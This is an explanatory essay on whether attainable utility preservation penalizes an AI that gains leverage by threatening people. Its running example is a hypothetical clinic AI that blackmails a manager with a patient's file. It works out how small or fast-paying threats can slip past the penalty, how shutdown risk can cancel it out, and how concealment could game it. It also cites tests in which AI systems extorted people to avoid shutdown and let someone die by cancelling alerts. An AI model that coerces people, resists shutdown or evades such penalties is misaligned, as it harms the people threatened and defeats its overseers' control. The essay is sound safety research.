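# Does attainable utility preservation penalize leverage an AI gains by threatening people?

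## How the penalty works and what a threat adds to an AI's abilities

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting an AI's side effects by lowering its reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve goals other than its assigned one. Alexander Turner proposed it in 2018. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave the standard formula, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) kept it unchanged.

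The penalty exists because designers often write rewards badly. A factory robot with a slightly wrong reward might break expensive equipment, which stays broken even if the designers later correct the reward. Turner and colleagues observed that such damage gets in the way of many goals, including the one the designers should have written. An AI that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals therefore has a good chance of staying able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is.

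An AI can also become more capable by threatening people. Suppose an AI that keeps a clinic's records threatens to release a patient's file unless the clinic's manager grants it more computing time. If the manager gives in, the AI gains a resource that makes it better able to achieve almost any goal. On the face of it, AUP should penalize that gain, but whether it does depends on details of the formula.

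### Rewards, policies and attainable utility

AUP belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent chooses actions to collect reward, a number it receives at each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use 0.996 by default, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.996 after one step, about 0.96 after ten and about 0.37 after 250. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. When γ is 0.996, that chance is 0.4 per cent, so the agent plans as though it had about 250 steps left.

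The same arithmetic turns a steady reward into a single total. An agent that collects 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. One that averages 0.4 per step has a total of 100, which is where the clinic AI starts.

AUP is based on optimal Q-values. An action's optimal Q-value for a given goal is the discounted total reward the AI can expect if it takes that action now and then follows the best possible policy for that goal. This measures the AI's ability to achieve the goal, also called the goal's attainable utility, even if the AI never pursues it. An AI that could frighten a manager into handing over money has a higher Q-value for every goal that money helps, whether or not it ever makes the threat.

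### The formula, and the price of a harmless action

To apply AUP, a designer picks one action as the no-op, the action of doing nothing, and supplies a set of auxiliary goals alongside the primary goal, which is the task the AI gets its reward for. Turner and colleagues use 30 auxiliary goals by default, each of which attaches a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state of the environment. For an action a in a situation s, the formula has three lines:

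Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The first line adds up how much the action changes the AI's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing, counting increases and decreases alike. The second line divides by the AI's total ability after a no-op, because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Without this division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by a thousand would make the penalty a thousand times larger, even though the goals would be the same. (This scale requires auxiliary rewards above zero. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead.) In the third line, R is the primary reward, and the penalty weight λ sets how much of it the AI loses for a given proportional change in ability.

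The default value of the penalty weight, λ, is 0.67. Turner and colleagues loosely suggest that λ expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be, and in practice the designer can start with a high value and lower it until the AI does something useful. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list the lack of a principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target as one of the original AUP's main weaknesses. AUP also needs the optimal Q-value of every auxiliary goal, which is hard to compute outside small environments.

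A routine task shows the size of the numbers. The clinic AI moves a lab result into the right patient's folder and earns a primary reward of 1. The calculation follows from the published formula and two assumptions. Doing nothing would leave the AI's ability at 100 for each of the 30 auxiliary goals. Filing the result leaves it one step behind on all of them, because it must close the folder before it could turn to anything else. One step of delay multiplies ability by 0.996, so:

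- ability after filing: 0.996 × 100 = 99.6 for each goal, a change of 0.4
- penalty: 30 × 0.4 = 12
- scale: 30 × 100 = 3,000
- cost to the AI: 0.67 × 12 / 3,000 = 0.00268
- AUP reward: 1 − 0.00268 = 0.99732

Doing nothing would earn a reward of 0 and cost nothing, so the AI files the result.

The number of auxiliary goals doesn't affect the penalty when the AI's ability to achieve each one changes by the same amount. Each point of change from 100 then adds 0.0067 to the penalty. When only some abilities change, the unchanged ones lower the average. If filing set the AI back on only 3 of the 30 goals, the penalty would be a tenth as large.

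The penalty can also be larger for gains in ability than for losses. The AI's ability cannot fall below zero, so the penalty for a loss is at most λ, or 0.67. But with auxiliary rewards of up to 1 per step, its ability could in principle rise from 100 to 250, and the penalty for that gain would be 0.67 × 150/100, or about 1.

### Why gains count, and why the comparison is with doing nothing now

It is easy to see why a designer would charge an AI for losing abilities. Charging it for gains looks odd, since nobody minds if an AI becomes better at the right task. Turner and colleagues defend the choice with a case about shutdown. Suppose an AI predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve no goal at all, so hiding somewhere in the factory raises its ability compared with the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would let it hide for free. Because AUP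 charges for absolute change, hiding is expensive. (The same feature creates what Turner called an approval incentive, a pressure on the AI not to change the chance that people shut it down.)

Threats count as gains in the formula because they give the AI leverage over people. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes only reductions in the states an agent can reach. It would not penalize a threat that only let the AI reach more states.

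The other design choice is the baseline, or point of comparison. One option is the state in which the AI started, but the penalty then includes changes the AI had no part in, such as the moving hands of a clock. Another is the state the world would be in if the AI had never acted, but this can lead the AI to undo its own work. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded for rescuing discarded items from a conveyor belt. It rescues a vase, collects the reward, and then throws the vase away, because the vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so every step with the vase intact adds to the penalty.

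AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that same moment. It penalizes a change once, when the AI makes it, and never penalizes inaction. The baseline also updates as the AI acts, so an ability the AI acquired yesterday is part of what it would have today if it did nothing.

### The waiting comparison, the budget and the increase-only version

As printed, the 2019 formula compares the AI's ability right after the action with its ability right after a single no-op. Turner and colleagues point out a case where this fails. In their example, an AI will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the AI does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so its ability to stay on has barely fallen. By the paper's arithmetic, disabling the switch at once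 changes that ability by only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a change of 250 at the default discount.

The remedy is to compare what the AI can do after taking the action and waiting a long time with what it can do after the same wait without the action. In the off-switch case, the AI is still running at the end of the wait if it took the action but has been shut down if it didn't, so the penalty is large. The planning agents in the 2019 experiments made this comparison on a small scale, with waits that ran until the ninth step.

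Turner's 2018 version already included a comparison with waiting, but it differs from the 2019 formula in other ways. It has no λ, and it covers every goal that a computer program could express, with more weight on simpler ones. The unit of impact is the AI's estimate of how much a trivial reference action, such as making one paperclip, would change its abilities. The designer gives the AI a budget of N units for a set period. The AI's score for a plan falls by the plan's total impact divided by the budget, and impact from earlier in the period still counts for as long as the AI keeps acting. Since goals in this version score between 0 and 1, a plan that exceeds the budget always scores worse than doing nothing. If making a paperclip changed the AI's ability from 100 by 0.1 and N were 10, the budget would allow one point of change in the period.

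The increase-only version, from 2020, drops the auxiliary goals. An AI mostly gains power in order to serve its own goal, Turner argued, and a clever one might manage this while its measured ability on some other set of goals stayed flat. So the primary goal is the one to track. Writing V for the best discounted total available from a given state, the amount the AI loses is:

λ × max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

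The numerator excludes reward that the AI earns at the current step, so the AI is not penalized for doing its job. It also ignores losses of ability, because cautious ways of working often reduce what an AI could achieve later and Turner did not want to discourage them. The denominator is what the AI would forgo by idling for one step, which is usually small. If an AI's best available total, V(s), is 100 and falls to 99.6 when it idles, and an action raises its later ability by 0.2 compared with idling, then with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 0.2/0.4, or 0.335. Under the 2019 formula, the penalty for the same change on a base of 100 would be 0.00134. The newer penalty still rarely exceeds λ, because an action that greatly raises ability also raises V(s) in the denominator.

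| Version | Goals it tracks | Point of comparison | Divisor | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | every computable goal | doing nothing, after a long wait | N times the effect of a trivial action | gains and losses |
| 2019 | a chosen or random auxiliary set | doing nothing for one step | total ability after a no-op | gains and losses |
| 2020, increase-only | the primary goal | doing nothing for one step | what one idle step would forgo | gains |

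### The parts of a threat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion as both a technique for getting people to act and a kind of reason why people act as they do. An AI's leverage depends on both, since a threat that doesn't change how anyone acts adds nothing to what the AI can achieve.

Threats also differ from offers. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes Robert Nozick's 1969 test, under which a proposal is a threat if it attaches consequences to a person's choice that are worse than in the "normal and expected course of events". A patient's file normally stays private, so a proposal to release it is a threat. If the AI proposed to clear the clinic's billing backlog in return for computing time, that would be an offer. Nozick's test and AUP both use a baseline, but Nozick's is for how the threatened person fares, while AUP's is for what the AI can achieve.

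*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. The demand is the $1,000, and the threatened harm is Bob's loss of $10,000. In the clinic, the AI demands computing time and threatens to release the file, which would harm both the patient and the manager.

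A threat also has to be credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* describes a well-known difficulty in explaining how threats work at all, which is that carrying one out is usually futile once the victim has refused. Alice would be $500 poorer and have gained nothing. The clinic AI would have released a file without getting any extra computing time, and it might well lose its access to the records. For the threat to work, the manager has to believe that the AI would release the file anyway.

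The last part is the concession, which is what the victim gives up. It can be smaller than the demand, for instance if the manager grants half of the computing time and asks for a week to find the rest.

### Where a threat enters the formula

Of these parts only the concession raises the AI's Q-values directly. Let p be the chance that the manager gives in. For an auxiliary goal that computing time would help,

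Qᵢ(s, threat) = p × (ability if the manager gives in) + (1 − p) × (ability if the manager refuses)

Suppose the extra computing time would raise the AI's ability from 100 to 120 on every auxiliary goal, a refusal would leave it at 100, and p is one half. Suppose also that doing nothing now would leave the AI without this threat, and ignore the step or two of delay. The result depends heavily on this assumption about doing nothing. The AI's expected ability after the threat is then 110. The penalty for this 10-point change is 0.067, which is 25 times the penalty for filing a lab result.

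The demand affects the penalty by setting how much the AI could gain. The harm and the threat's credibility affect it only through p, the manager's chance of giving in. If a more damaging file raised p to 0.8, expected ability would be 116 and the penalty would be 0.107. If the manager did not believe the threat, p would be zero and there would be no penalty, however horrifying the threat was.

The penalty has no separate term for the patient's suffering. One of the 30 random goals might reward keeping the file private, but even that goal's Q-value would not fall when the AI made the threat. This is because a Q-value measures how well the AI could do if it followed the best policy for that goal from the next step on, and under that policy the AI would never carry out the threat.

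Harm to the AI itself can also affect the penalty. If the manager responded to the threat by restricting the AI's access, so that a refusal left its ability at 80, the expected ability would be half of 120 plus half of 80, or 100, and the penalty would be zero. The formula averages over the manager's possible responses before taking the absolute value, so a threat that might greatly increase the AI's ability or reduce it just as much can register as no change. With 30 auxiliary goals, the gains and losses would seldom cancel exactly on each one, but the penalty would be small if they came close.

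All of these quantities concern the AI. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) places AUP among methods that protect futures but notes the same limit, since the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. AUP can therefore discourage coercion only to the extent that coercion changes what the AI can do.

Coercive leverage is the extra ability an AI has because people would give in to its threats, and in the first version of the clinic case it amounts to 10 points. The question is whether the penalty rises with that figure, and by how much. At the default settings, the AI receives a single penalty of 0.067 for those 10 points. If the computing time helps its primary goal as much as it helps the others, the threat also adds about 10 to the total primary reward the AI can expect. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 on small tasks with a total reward of 1. For an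 AI that collects reward for hundreds of steps, a penalty of that size could include every point of leverage and still be much smaller than what the AI gains from the threat.

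## The case that coercive leverage is penalized as a gain in power

In 2018, the year he proposed AUP, Turner published a list of properties that a good impact measure should have. An impact measure scores how much an AI changes the world, so that designers can penalize large changes. A commenter on the list worried that an AI might deliberately cause extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme. When the commenter asked whether impact measures could do anything about this, Turner replied, "I think so."

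Turner argued over several replies that if extortion makes the AI more powerful, AUP penalizes the gain. He added that AUP also seems to limit how hard the AI tries, which should keep its ambitions small. And an AI that extorts the people who can switch it off changes the chance that they will do so, which adds to the penalty. Turner hesitated to claim that these reasons covered every scheme, but he doubted that an AI under AUP would choose a plan with such an offensive component.

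### Extortion as a gain in power

Turner uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money, computing time and access to records all give an AI this kind of power, and an extortionist might demand any of them. The extra computing time in the clinic would raise the AI's Q-values by the same amount whether the AI bought, found or extorted it. A designer using AUP therefore doesn't need to define coercion or teach the AI to recognize it.

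The 2018 formula also closes some obvious loopholes. It adds up absolute changes, so later actions can only increase the total. The clinic AI could not cancel the penalty by handing back computing time it had extorted. Writing a second program to make the threats would not help either, because the formula does not depend on who is to blame. Turner argued that an AI would be penalized about as much for creating a high-impact successor as for being one.

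### No ability changes alone

An AI might still look for a threat that helps with its primary goal and nothing else. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner introduced AUP, contains a theorem against this, under the name "no free attainable utility". Writing u_A for the primary goal, it states:

If Q(action) ≠ Q(no-op) for u_A, then Q(action) ≠ Q(no-op) for at least one other goal u.

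In this version, a goal is a rule for scoring a sequence of the AI's actions and observations. Turner's proof starts from the fact that the AI always controls its own actions. If a threat makes the AI better able to achieve its primary goal, the improvement must therefore come from what it expects to observe: some observation that scores well, such as a message granting more computing time, has become more likely. Other goals also give that observation a high score, so the AI becomes better able to achieve them too. The argument for a loss of ability is similar.

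A commenter on Turner's post found a gap in the proof. An action can make a good observation more likely while also making a bad one more likely, so it may not help on balance. The commenter repaired the theorem by constructing the second goal by hand. For example, a goal could score 1 for every history that begins with the threat and 0 for every history that begins with doing nothing. The AI's ability to achieve that goal differs between the two. But the same construction works for any action other than doing nothing, such as filing a lab result, so the theorem does little to distinguish threats from other actions.

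The argument also needs the full set of computable goals. The theorem guarantees that some other ability changes but doesn't identify which, so a list of 30 random goals may miss it. The 2018 version tracks every computable goal, though Turner accepted that no real application could do this.

A threat can incur a very small penalty when the list of auxiliary goals is finite. Suppose the manager's concession is worth an expected 10 points on one of the clinic AI's 30 auxiliary goals and nothing on the others. Under the 2019 formula, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/3,000, or about 0.0022, which is less than the 0.0027 penalty for filing a lab result. If the concession helped with none of the 30 goals, the AI would incur no penalty for it.

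Even the full set of goals guarantees only that the penalty is above zero. The 2018 formula halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in the program that expresses it, so a 20-bit goal has a weight of about one in a million and a 100-bit goal has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. If a threat changed only the AI's ability to achieve complicated goals, the penalty could be too small to matter.

To argue that the penalty will be large, Turner relies on a different idea, that power helps with many goals, so an agent's abilities to achieve them tend to rise and fall together. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that an agent that dies can't achieve either of two goals, while one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. He also said that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the 2019 paper, and that he began his later work on power-seeking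 to find one.

If abilities rise and fall together, a random set of goals is enough to catch an AI that extorts money or computing time, because nearly every goal benefits from those. A random set would be worse at catching narrow concessions. For example, the clinic AI might demand that the manager mark all its filing as correct, which would raise its primary reward but help with hardly anything else. Turner's 2018 post suggested tracking the primary goal itself, as his increase-only version later did. That kind of penalty would detect even this concession.

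### A limit on how hard the AI tries

The 2018 budget illustrates Turner's point about effort most clearly. With a budget of one point, a threat with an expected gain of 10 points would use ten times the budget, so the AI would rather do nothing. To stay within the budget, it would have to demand about a tenth as much computing time, so it would gain much less from threatening anyone.

Turner advised designers to start with a very small budget, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the AI became useful. He also expected AUP to penalize general self-improvement steeply, since a more intelligent AI is better at almost everything. An AI that wanted computing time to make itself more intelligent would be penalized either way.

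All of this limits what the AI can gain but doesn't address the harm it threatens. The commenter who raised extortion replied that causing extreme suffering might take very little physical activity compared with what the AI would normally do to achieve its goal.

The limit also depends on people keeping the budget small. On AXRP, Turner imagined a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. He expected competition between firms to push some to set it too high, and gave this as one reason he had become less hopeful about impact measures for very advanced AI.

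The 2019 formula sets no limit on impact, so an AI with enough reward at stake will accept the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this by using separate terms for obedience, the task reward and an extended form of AUP, with weights far enough apart that obedience and the AUP term always come before the task. For an AI built this way, better task performance could not outweigh the penalty for a large gain in leverage, provided the AUP term registered the gain.

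### Why the worst harms might require power

AUP has no term for suffering, so even if it penalizes gains in power, why would that protect people from an AI that is willing to hurt them? Turner answered in his 2020 essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, where he conjectured that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned if an AI that pursues it perfectly does something other than what people want. A catastrophe, in Turner's sense, destroys people's ability to get what they want.

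The conjecture follows from two claims:

- As long as people keep control of the future, their long-term ability to get what they want stays reasonably high.
- Realistically, an AI has a reason to take that control away only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

The second claim rests on competition for resources. Most goals require resources, and when one agent uses them, another can't. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them with people's land and energy, even if it has no hostility toward people.

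The best argument for Turner's position is that the penalty could remove the AI's motive for extortion. The clinic AI threatens to release the file to get computing time, which would help it achieve its goal. The patient's distress is not part of that goal. If the penalty cancels out the benefit of the extra computing time, the AI has no reason to make the threat, and nobody needs to measure the patient's suffering. Turner, again as TurnTrout, made the general argument in a later review of his 2018 post. He argued that an AI without an "evil" goal seems to have a reason to hurt people only to become more able to achieve its own goals, so he proposed penalizing it for becoming more able.

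The conjecture has exceptions, most of which Turner listed himself. An AI that values harm for its own sake would need no further reason to cause a catastrophe. An AI could also cause one by accident, for instance by mismanaging a power grid in a way that led to nuclear war. Turner also considered only a single capable AI, not what might happen if many people deployed similar ones.

The conjecture also doesn't establish the conclusion that AUP needs. A commenter in *Human values are complicated and fragile* compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen. That is true, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe even if an AI that didn't seek power would cause one some other way. The commenter suggested a stronger claim, that any catastrophic optimal policy for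 a non-evil goal is catastrophic because of power-seeking. AUP's defenders need something like this, and Turner's two supporting claims are informal.

Even the stronger claim would cover only catastrophes. Releasing one patient's file would be terrible for the patient, but people in general would remain able to get what they want. Turner accepted this limit in 2018, when he told the commenter that preventing temporary harms would be a bonus, not the main purpose of an impact measure. He wanted people to be able to recover from whatever the AI did. The conjecture therefore gives reason to think that AUP would stop an AI from extorting its way to control of a country, but much less reason to think that it would help the clinic's manager.

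### Threatening the people who hold the switch

Turner's remaining argument, which is based on the approval incentive, does apply to the manager. That incentive is strong because a change in the chance of shutdown changes all of the AI's abilities at once.

His 2018 post illustrates it with an AI that has three goals, each worth 1 if the AI is standing in a particular square. The AI believes there is a 95 per cent chance that a human will shut it down, so disabling the off-switch would raise its ability to achieve each goal by 0.95. The example sets the unit of impact at 0.5 and the budget at one unit, which makes the scaled penalty 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. No goal is worth more than 1, so the AI leaves the switch alone. It would also incur a penalty of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, for shutting itself down, because it would lose its 5 per cent chance of staying on.

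In the clinic, a threat can also raise the chance of shutdown. This example uses the 2019 formula with the waiting comparison, which gives people time to react before the AI does anything else, and assumes that every auxiliary goal is affected equally. The AI's ability is 100 if it is active and 0 if someone has shut it down. Normally the chance of shutdown is 5 per cent. A threat would raise the AI's ability to 120 if it stayed active, but the clinic's staff would notice, and the chance of shutdown would rise to 60 per cent.

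- expected ability without the threat: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- expected ability with the threat: 0.40 × 120 = 48
- change: 47 points, or about 49 per cent of 95
- penalty: 0.67 × 47/95 ≈ 0.33

If the staff did not react, the AI's expected ability would rise from 95 to 114 and the penalty would be 0.134. Their reaction makes the penalty for the threat about two and a half times as large.

This supports Turner's view, but the result depends on the numbers, because the gain and the risk can cancel in the average. If the threat raised the AI's ability to 237.5 at the same 60 per cent risk, its expected ability would be 0.40 × 237.5, which is 95. The penalty would be zero. A gain that large is close to the maximum of 250 under the default settings, but when the risk is lower a much smaller gain is enough. For a threat that raises ability to 120, the penalty falls and then rises again as shutdown becomes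 more likely:

| Chance of shutdown after the threat | Expected ability | Change from 95 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 114 | +19 | 0.134 |
| 10% | 108 | +13 | 0.092 |
| 20% | 96 | +1 | 0.007 |
| 40% | 72 | −23 | 0.162 |
| 60% | 48 | −47 | 0.331 |
| 100% | 0 | −95 | 0.670 |

A moderate chance that people will respond therefore reduces the penalty for the threat, and a chance of about 21 per cent reduces it to zero.

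Turner's position has a partial defence. If a threat affects the primary goal in the same way as the others, a threat with no penalty also has no expected benefit, so the AI has no reason to make it. The danger comes from threats that help more with the primary goal than with the others. Suppose the computing time would raise the AI's ability to achieve its primary goal to 160 and its other abilities to 120. With a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, its expected ability on the primary goal rises from 95 to 128, and the penalty for that 33-point gain is 0.007.

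In the case with a 60 per cent chance of shutdown, an AI without any penalty would expect to lose 47 points of primary reward by making the threat, which should deter it far more than the extra 0.33 from AUP. But that AI could improve its position by hiding what it had done or disabling the switch. AUP penalizes those steps too, and so helps to preserve people's ability to respond.

The approval incentive can discourage ordinary work. If the staff were suspicious and each filed result raised the chance of shutdown from 5 to 6 per cent, the AI would incur a penalty of about 0.007 for filing, even without the usual delay. One commenter on Turner's post feared that an AI under AUP might be unable to do anything useful if most of its actions made people slightly more likely to turn it off. Turner was more optimistic, and expected the same effect to steer the AI away from actions that people would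 dislike.

### What the argument assumes about people

For the approval incentive to work against extortion, the people under threat have to notice it. Turner thought this was close to automatic. A threat only works if the victim knows about it, so an AI can't secretly extort the people who hold the switch. (It might still extort a different group and make them keep quiet.)

His 2018 post lists concealment among the ways an AI could try to game the penalty. To prevent this, he proposed heavily penalizing any action that doesn't make the primary goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He expected this to apply to most evasive steps, since they tend not to contribute to the goal. It wouldn't apply to the threat, because extorting computing time makes the goal more attainable.

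The people who notice must also control the switch. If the manager had to persuade an outside software company to shut the AI down, the chance of shutdown might rise only from 5 to 10 per cent. The penalty would then be 0.092, lower than if the manager were powerless.

Finally, people have to remain willing to shut the AI down. A manager who has just given in may leave it running for fear that it will release the file. The chance of shutdown then stays at 5 per cent, and the AI's only penalty is the 0.134 for its gain in ability. The penalty is the same if the clinic was already likely to retire the AI. With a 60 per cent chance of shutdown both before and after the threat, expected ability rises from 40 to 48, which is again a 20 per cent change. Turner suggested that people commit in advance to leaving the AI on unless they see it behave badly, so that it has something to lose. They would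 also have to follow through and shut the AI down while it was threatening them.

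## The case that a small threat can be the cheapest route

When the commenter asked about extortion in 2018, Turner first answered that AUP limits how hard an AI tries and gives it an approval incentive. The commenter then asked whether extortion might sometimes be the lowest-impact way to achieve a goal. If so, an AI under AUP would have a reason to prefer extortion to honest work. After this second question, Turner added that AUP also penalizes any power gained by extortion, though an AI gains little power if its demands are small.

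The discussion had begun with extreme suffering inside a computer simulation, a harm that requires no outward action. (Some philosophers think a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind could suffer.) Turner agreed that AUP does nothing to prevent this, partly because in the formal models behind it, the AI's own reasoning has no effect on the world. The commenter then raised suffering that an AI inflicts to bargain, which might also take little physical activity.

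Threats take little effort. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, describes a test in which an AI assistant managing a company's email resorted to extortion when it faced shutdown. Causing serious harm can be just as easy. In another scenario, an AI in charge of emergency alerts cancelled them in 65 per cent of simulations, although it knew they would have saved a person's life.

Turner replied that AUP measures changes in Q-values, not physical activity, so an email that won the AI control of a hospital would have a large impact even if it took a second to send. This answers the point about physical activity, but not the question about the lowest-impact route. A threat incurs a small penalty under AUP only if it changes the AI's abilities very little, and a threat with a small enough demand does that.

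The commenter also suggested ways around the approval incentive. The AI could extort people other than its overseers and make them keep quiet. Or it could force its overseers to leave it running only until they had planned to switch it off anyway. Turner thought nobody would believe the second kind of threat.

The commenter also disputed Turner's view that preventing temporary harms would only be a bonus. The commenter replied that most people see impact measures as a way to avoid bad side effects, and that a temporary harm is still a bad side effect. The commenter asked which property on Turner's list would rule out extortion, and Turner wasn't sure that the list should include one.

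### Small demands and grave harms

A threat can be small because it demands a small concession or because it threatens little harm. Under AUP, only the size of the concession directly affects the penalty.

Suppose the clinic AI can demand either one night of extra computing time, which would raise its ability from 100 to 102, or a permanent larger server, which would raise it to 130. It can threaten to release either a list of appointment times or a patient's psychiatric notes. Assume that the manager is certain to give in, that nobody shuts the AI down, and that every auxiliary goal benefits equally. The published formula then gives these penalties at the default weight:

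- one night of computing time: 0.67 × 2/100 = 0.0134
- a permanent server: 0.67 × 30/100 = 0.201

The penalty does not depend on which records the AI threatens to release. Threatening to expose psychiatric notes to get one night of computing time therefore incurs a fifteenth of the penalty for threatening to release appointment times to get a server. The smaller penalty equals the one for filing five lab results.

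An honest trade for the same concession incurs the same penalty. If the AI offers to clear the billing backlog in return for one night of computing time, and the manager accepts, the AI's ability again rises from 100 to 102. The penalty depends only on that rise, not on whether the manager agreed willingly or out of fear.

A trade can even incur a larger total penalty, because the AI has to keep its side of the bargain. Suppose that clearing the backlog takes 50 steps, earns no reward, and sets the AI back by one step each time, as filing did. Each step adds a penalty of 0.00268, and the discounted total is about 0.12, or nine times the penalty for the concession. A successful threat requires no such work, since the AI leaves the file where it is.

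### When the honest route changes more

Honest work often makes an AI more capable in general. It might need new software, a bigger server or access to more records to finish a large job, and these would help with other goals too. AUP penalizes these gains even when everyone involved welcomes them.

Suppose the clinic AI must merge thousands of duplicate records by Friday, for a reward of 1. The honest route is to have the clinic lease a permanent server, which raises the AI's ability by 30 per cent. The alternative is to threaten to release a file unless the manager lends it the clinic's computers overnight, which raises its ability by 2 per cent. Treat each route as a single action that is certain to succeed, and assume that no other primary reward is at stake. At the default weight, the net rewards are:

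- honest route: 1 − 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.799, or about 0.80
- threat: 1 − 0.67 × 0.02 = 0.9866, or about 0.99

The AI makes the threat. Under the primary reward alone, it would have been indifferent between the two options, so in this case the AUP penalty makes it prefer coercion.

The agent could still favor the honest route if it did the job better. At the default penalty weight, the honest route would need to earn about 0.19 more reward than the threat, which is the difference between their penalties. A larger weight would require a larger advantage.

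### What happens as the designer lowers the weight

Turner advised starting with a high λ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. In the clinic, the threat becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 50, because 1 − 0.02λ is then positive. The honest route becomes worthwhile only when λ is below 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Net reward, honest route | Net reward, threat | What the AI does |
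|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −17.00 | −0.20 | nothing |
| 40 | −11.00 | 0.20 | threatens |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0.80 | threatens |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.94 | threatens |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 | threatens |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | either |

A designer who follows the advice therefore first sees the AI merge the records when λ drops just below 50. If the designer checks only that the job is done, they will stop lowering λ there and end up with an AI that threatens people.

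A designer who notices the threat has no good value of λ to choose. Raising λ above 50 stops the AI from working. Lowering it improves the honest route's score, but the threat scores higher until λ reaches zero, where the two tie. As λ falls from a high value, the honest route would beat doing nothing before the threat does only if it earned more than 15 times as much reward, because it changes the AI's abilities 15 times as much. The designer could add a penalty for threats to the primary reward, but AUP is meant to protect people from harms that the designer didn't think to list.

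In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds, one of which let the agent either push a crate irreversibly into a corner or take a more careful path to its goal. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it every other ability. Below 1 it reached the goal, and it began to cause side effects only when λ was small. They concluded that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the AI is effective. But the harmful route had the larger impact in that world, because pushing the crate into the corner removed options that the careful path preserved, whereas the harmful route in the clinic has the smaller impact.

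Turner later worked out a condition under which lowering the weight λ is safe. Suppose plans score between 0 and 1, the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3, and every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan. As the designer lowers λ, a reasonable plan appears first, and λ can fall to a third of its value at that point before any catastrophe becomes worthwhile. Turner expected designers to reach reasonable plans before power-seeking ones, but acknowledged that he had skipped over this detail in his idealized account.

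The clinic's threat does not meet the condition, since it has a fifteenth of the honest route's impact. It isn't a counterexample to Turner's result, which covers only catastrophes, because releasing one patient's file is not a catastrophe in his sense. But it shows that the result offers no protection against serious harms that are not catastrophic.

### Concessions that pay at once

The increase-only version does not penalize another kind of small threat. It does not count the reward that the AI earns at the current step, so a concession that gives the AI its reward immediately and changes nothing afterwards incurs no penalty.

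Suppose the AI has misfiled today's records and threatens to release a patient's file unless the manager signs them off as correct. The signature gives the AI an immediate reward of 1. Afterwards, the AI's best available total is 100, the same as if it had done nothing. The numerator of the penalty is therefore max(100 − 100, 0) = 0, so the AI keeps the whole reward however high the designer sets λ.

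If making the threat used up an opportunity, the AI's later total might fall below 100. This version doesn't penalize losses, so the result would be the same.

A standing arrangement is different. Suppose the manager agrees to sign off future batches too, which adds 5 to the AI's later total, and suppose the chance to make this demand disappears if the AI waits. The calculation is:

- gain in later ability: 105 − 100 = 5
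- best total now: 1 + 0.996 × 105 = 105.58
- total after one idle step: 0.996 × 100 = 99.6
- divisor: 105.58 − 99.6 = 5.98
- penalty: λ × 5/5.98 ≈ 0.84λ

At the default weight, the penalty is 0.56, well below the arrangement's total benefit of 5.98. At a weight of 10, the penalty rises to about 8.4, so the AI would not demand the arrangement, but it would still extort a single signature. A high weight therefore pushes the AI away from lasting leverage and toward threats with an immediate payoff.

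Turner accepted that ignoring the current reward is safe only if an AI can safely pursue reward one step at a time. That condition fails if the AI can earn reward by frightening someone into signing something.

### Many small threats

If one small threat carries only a small penalty, an AI might make many of them, but AUP penalizes the combined gain. Suppose the clinic AI sends one message that threatens 15 members of staff, each of whom gives up something worth 2 points of ability. The gains add up to 30 points, and the penalty under the 2019 formula is 0.201, the same as for the server.

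But the reward can also add up. If each concession also earns a primary reward of 1, the message earns 15 and incurs a penalty of 0.201. The AI would send it at any weight below 50, the same limit as for a single threat. The 2018 budget is stricter, because a plan that exceeds it is never better than doing nothing. With a budget of 10 points, the AI could make at most five such threats.

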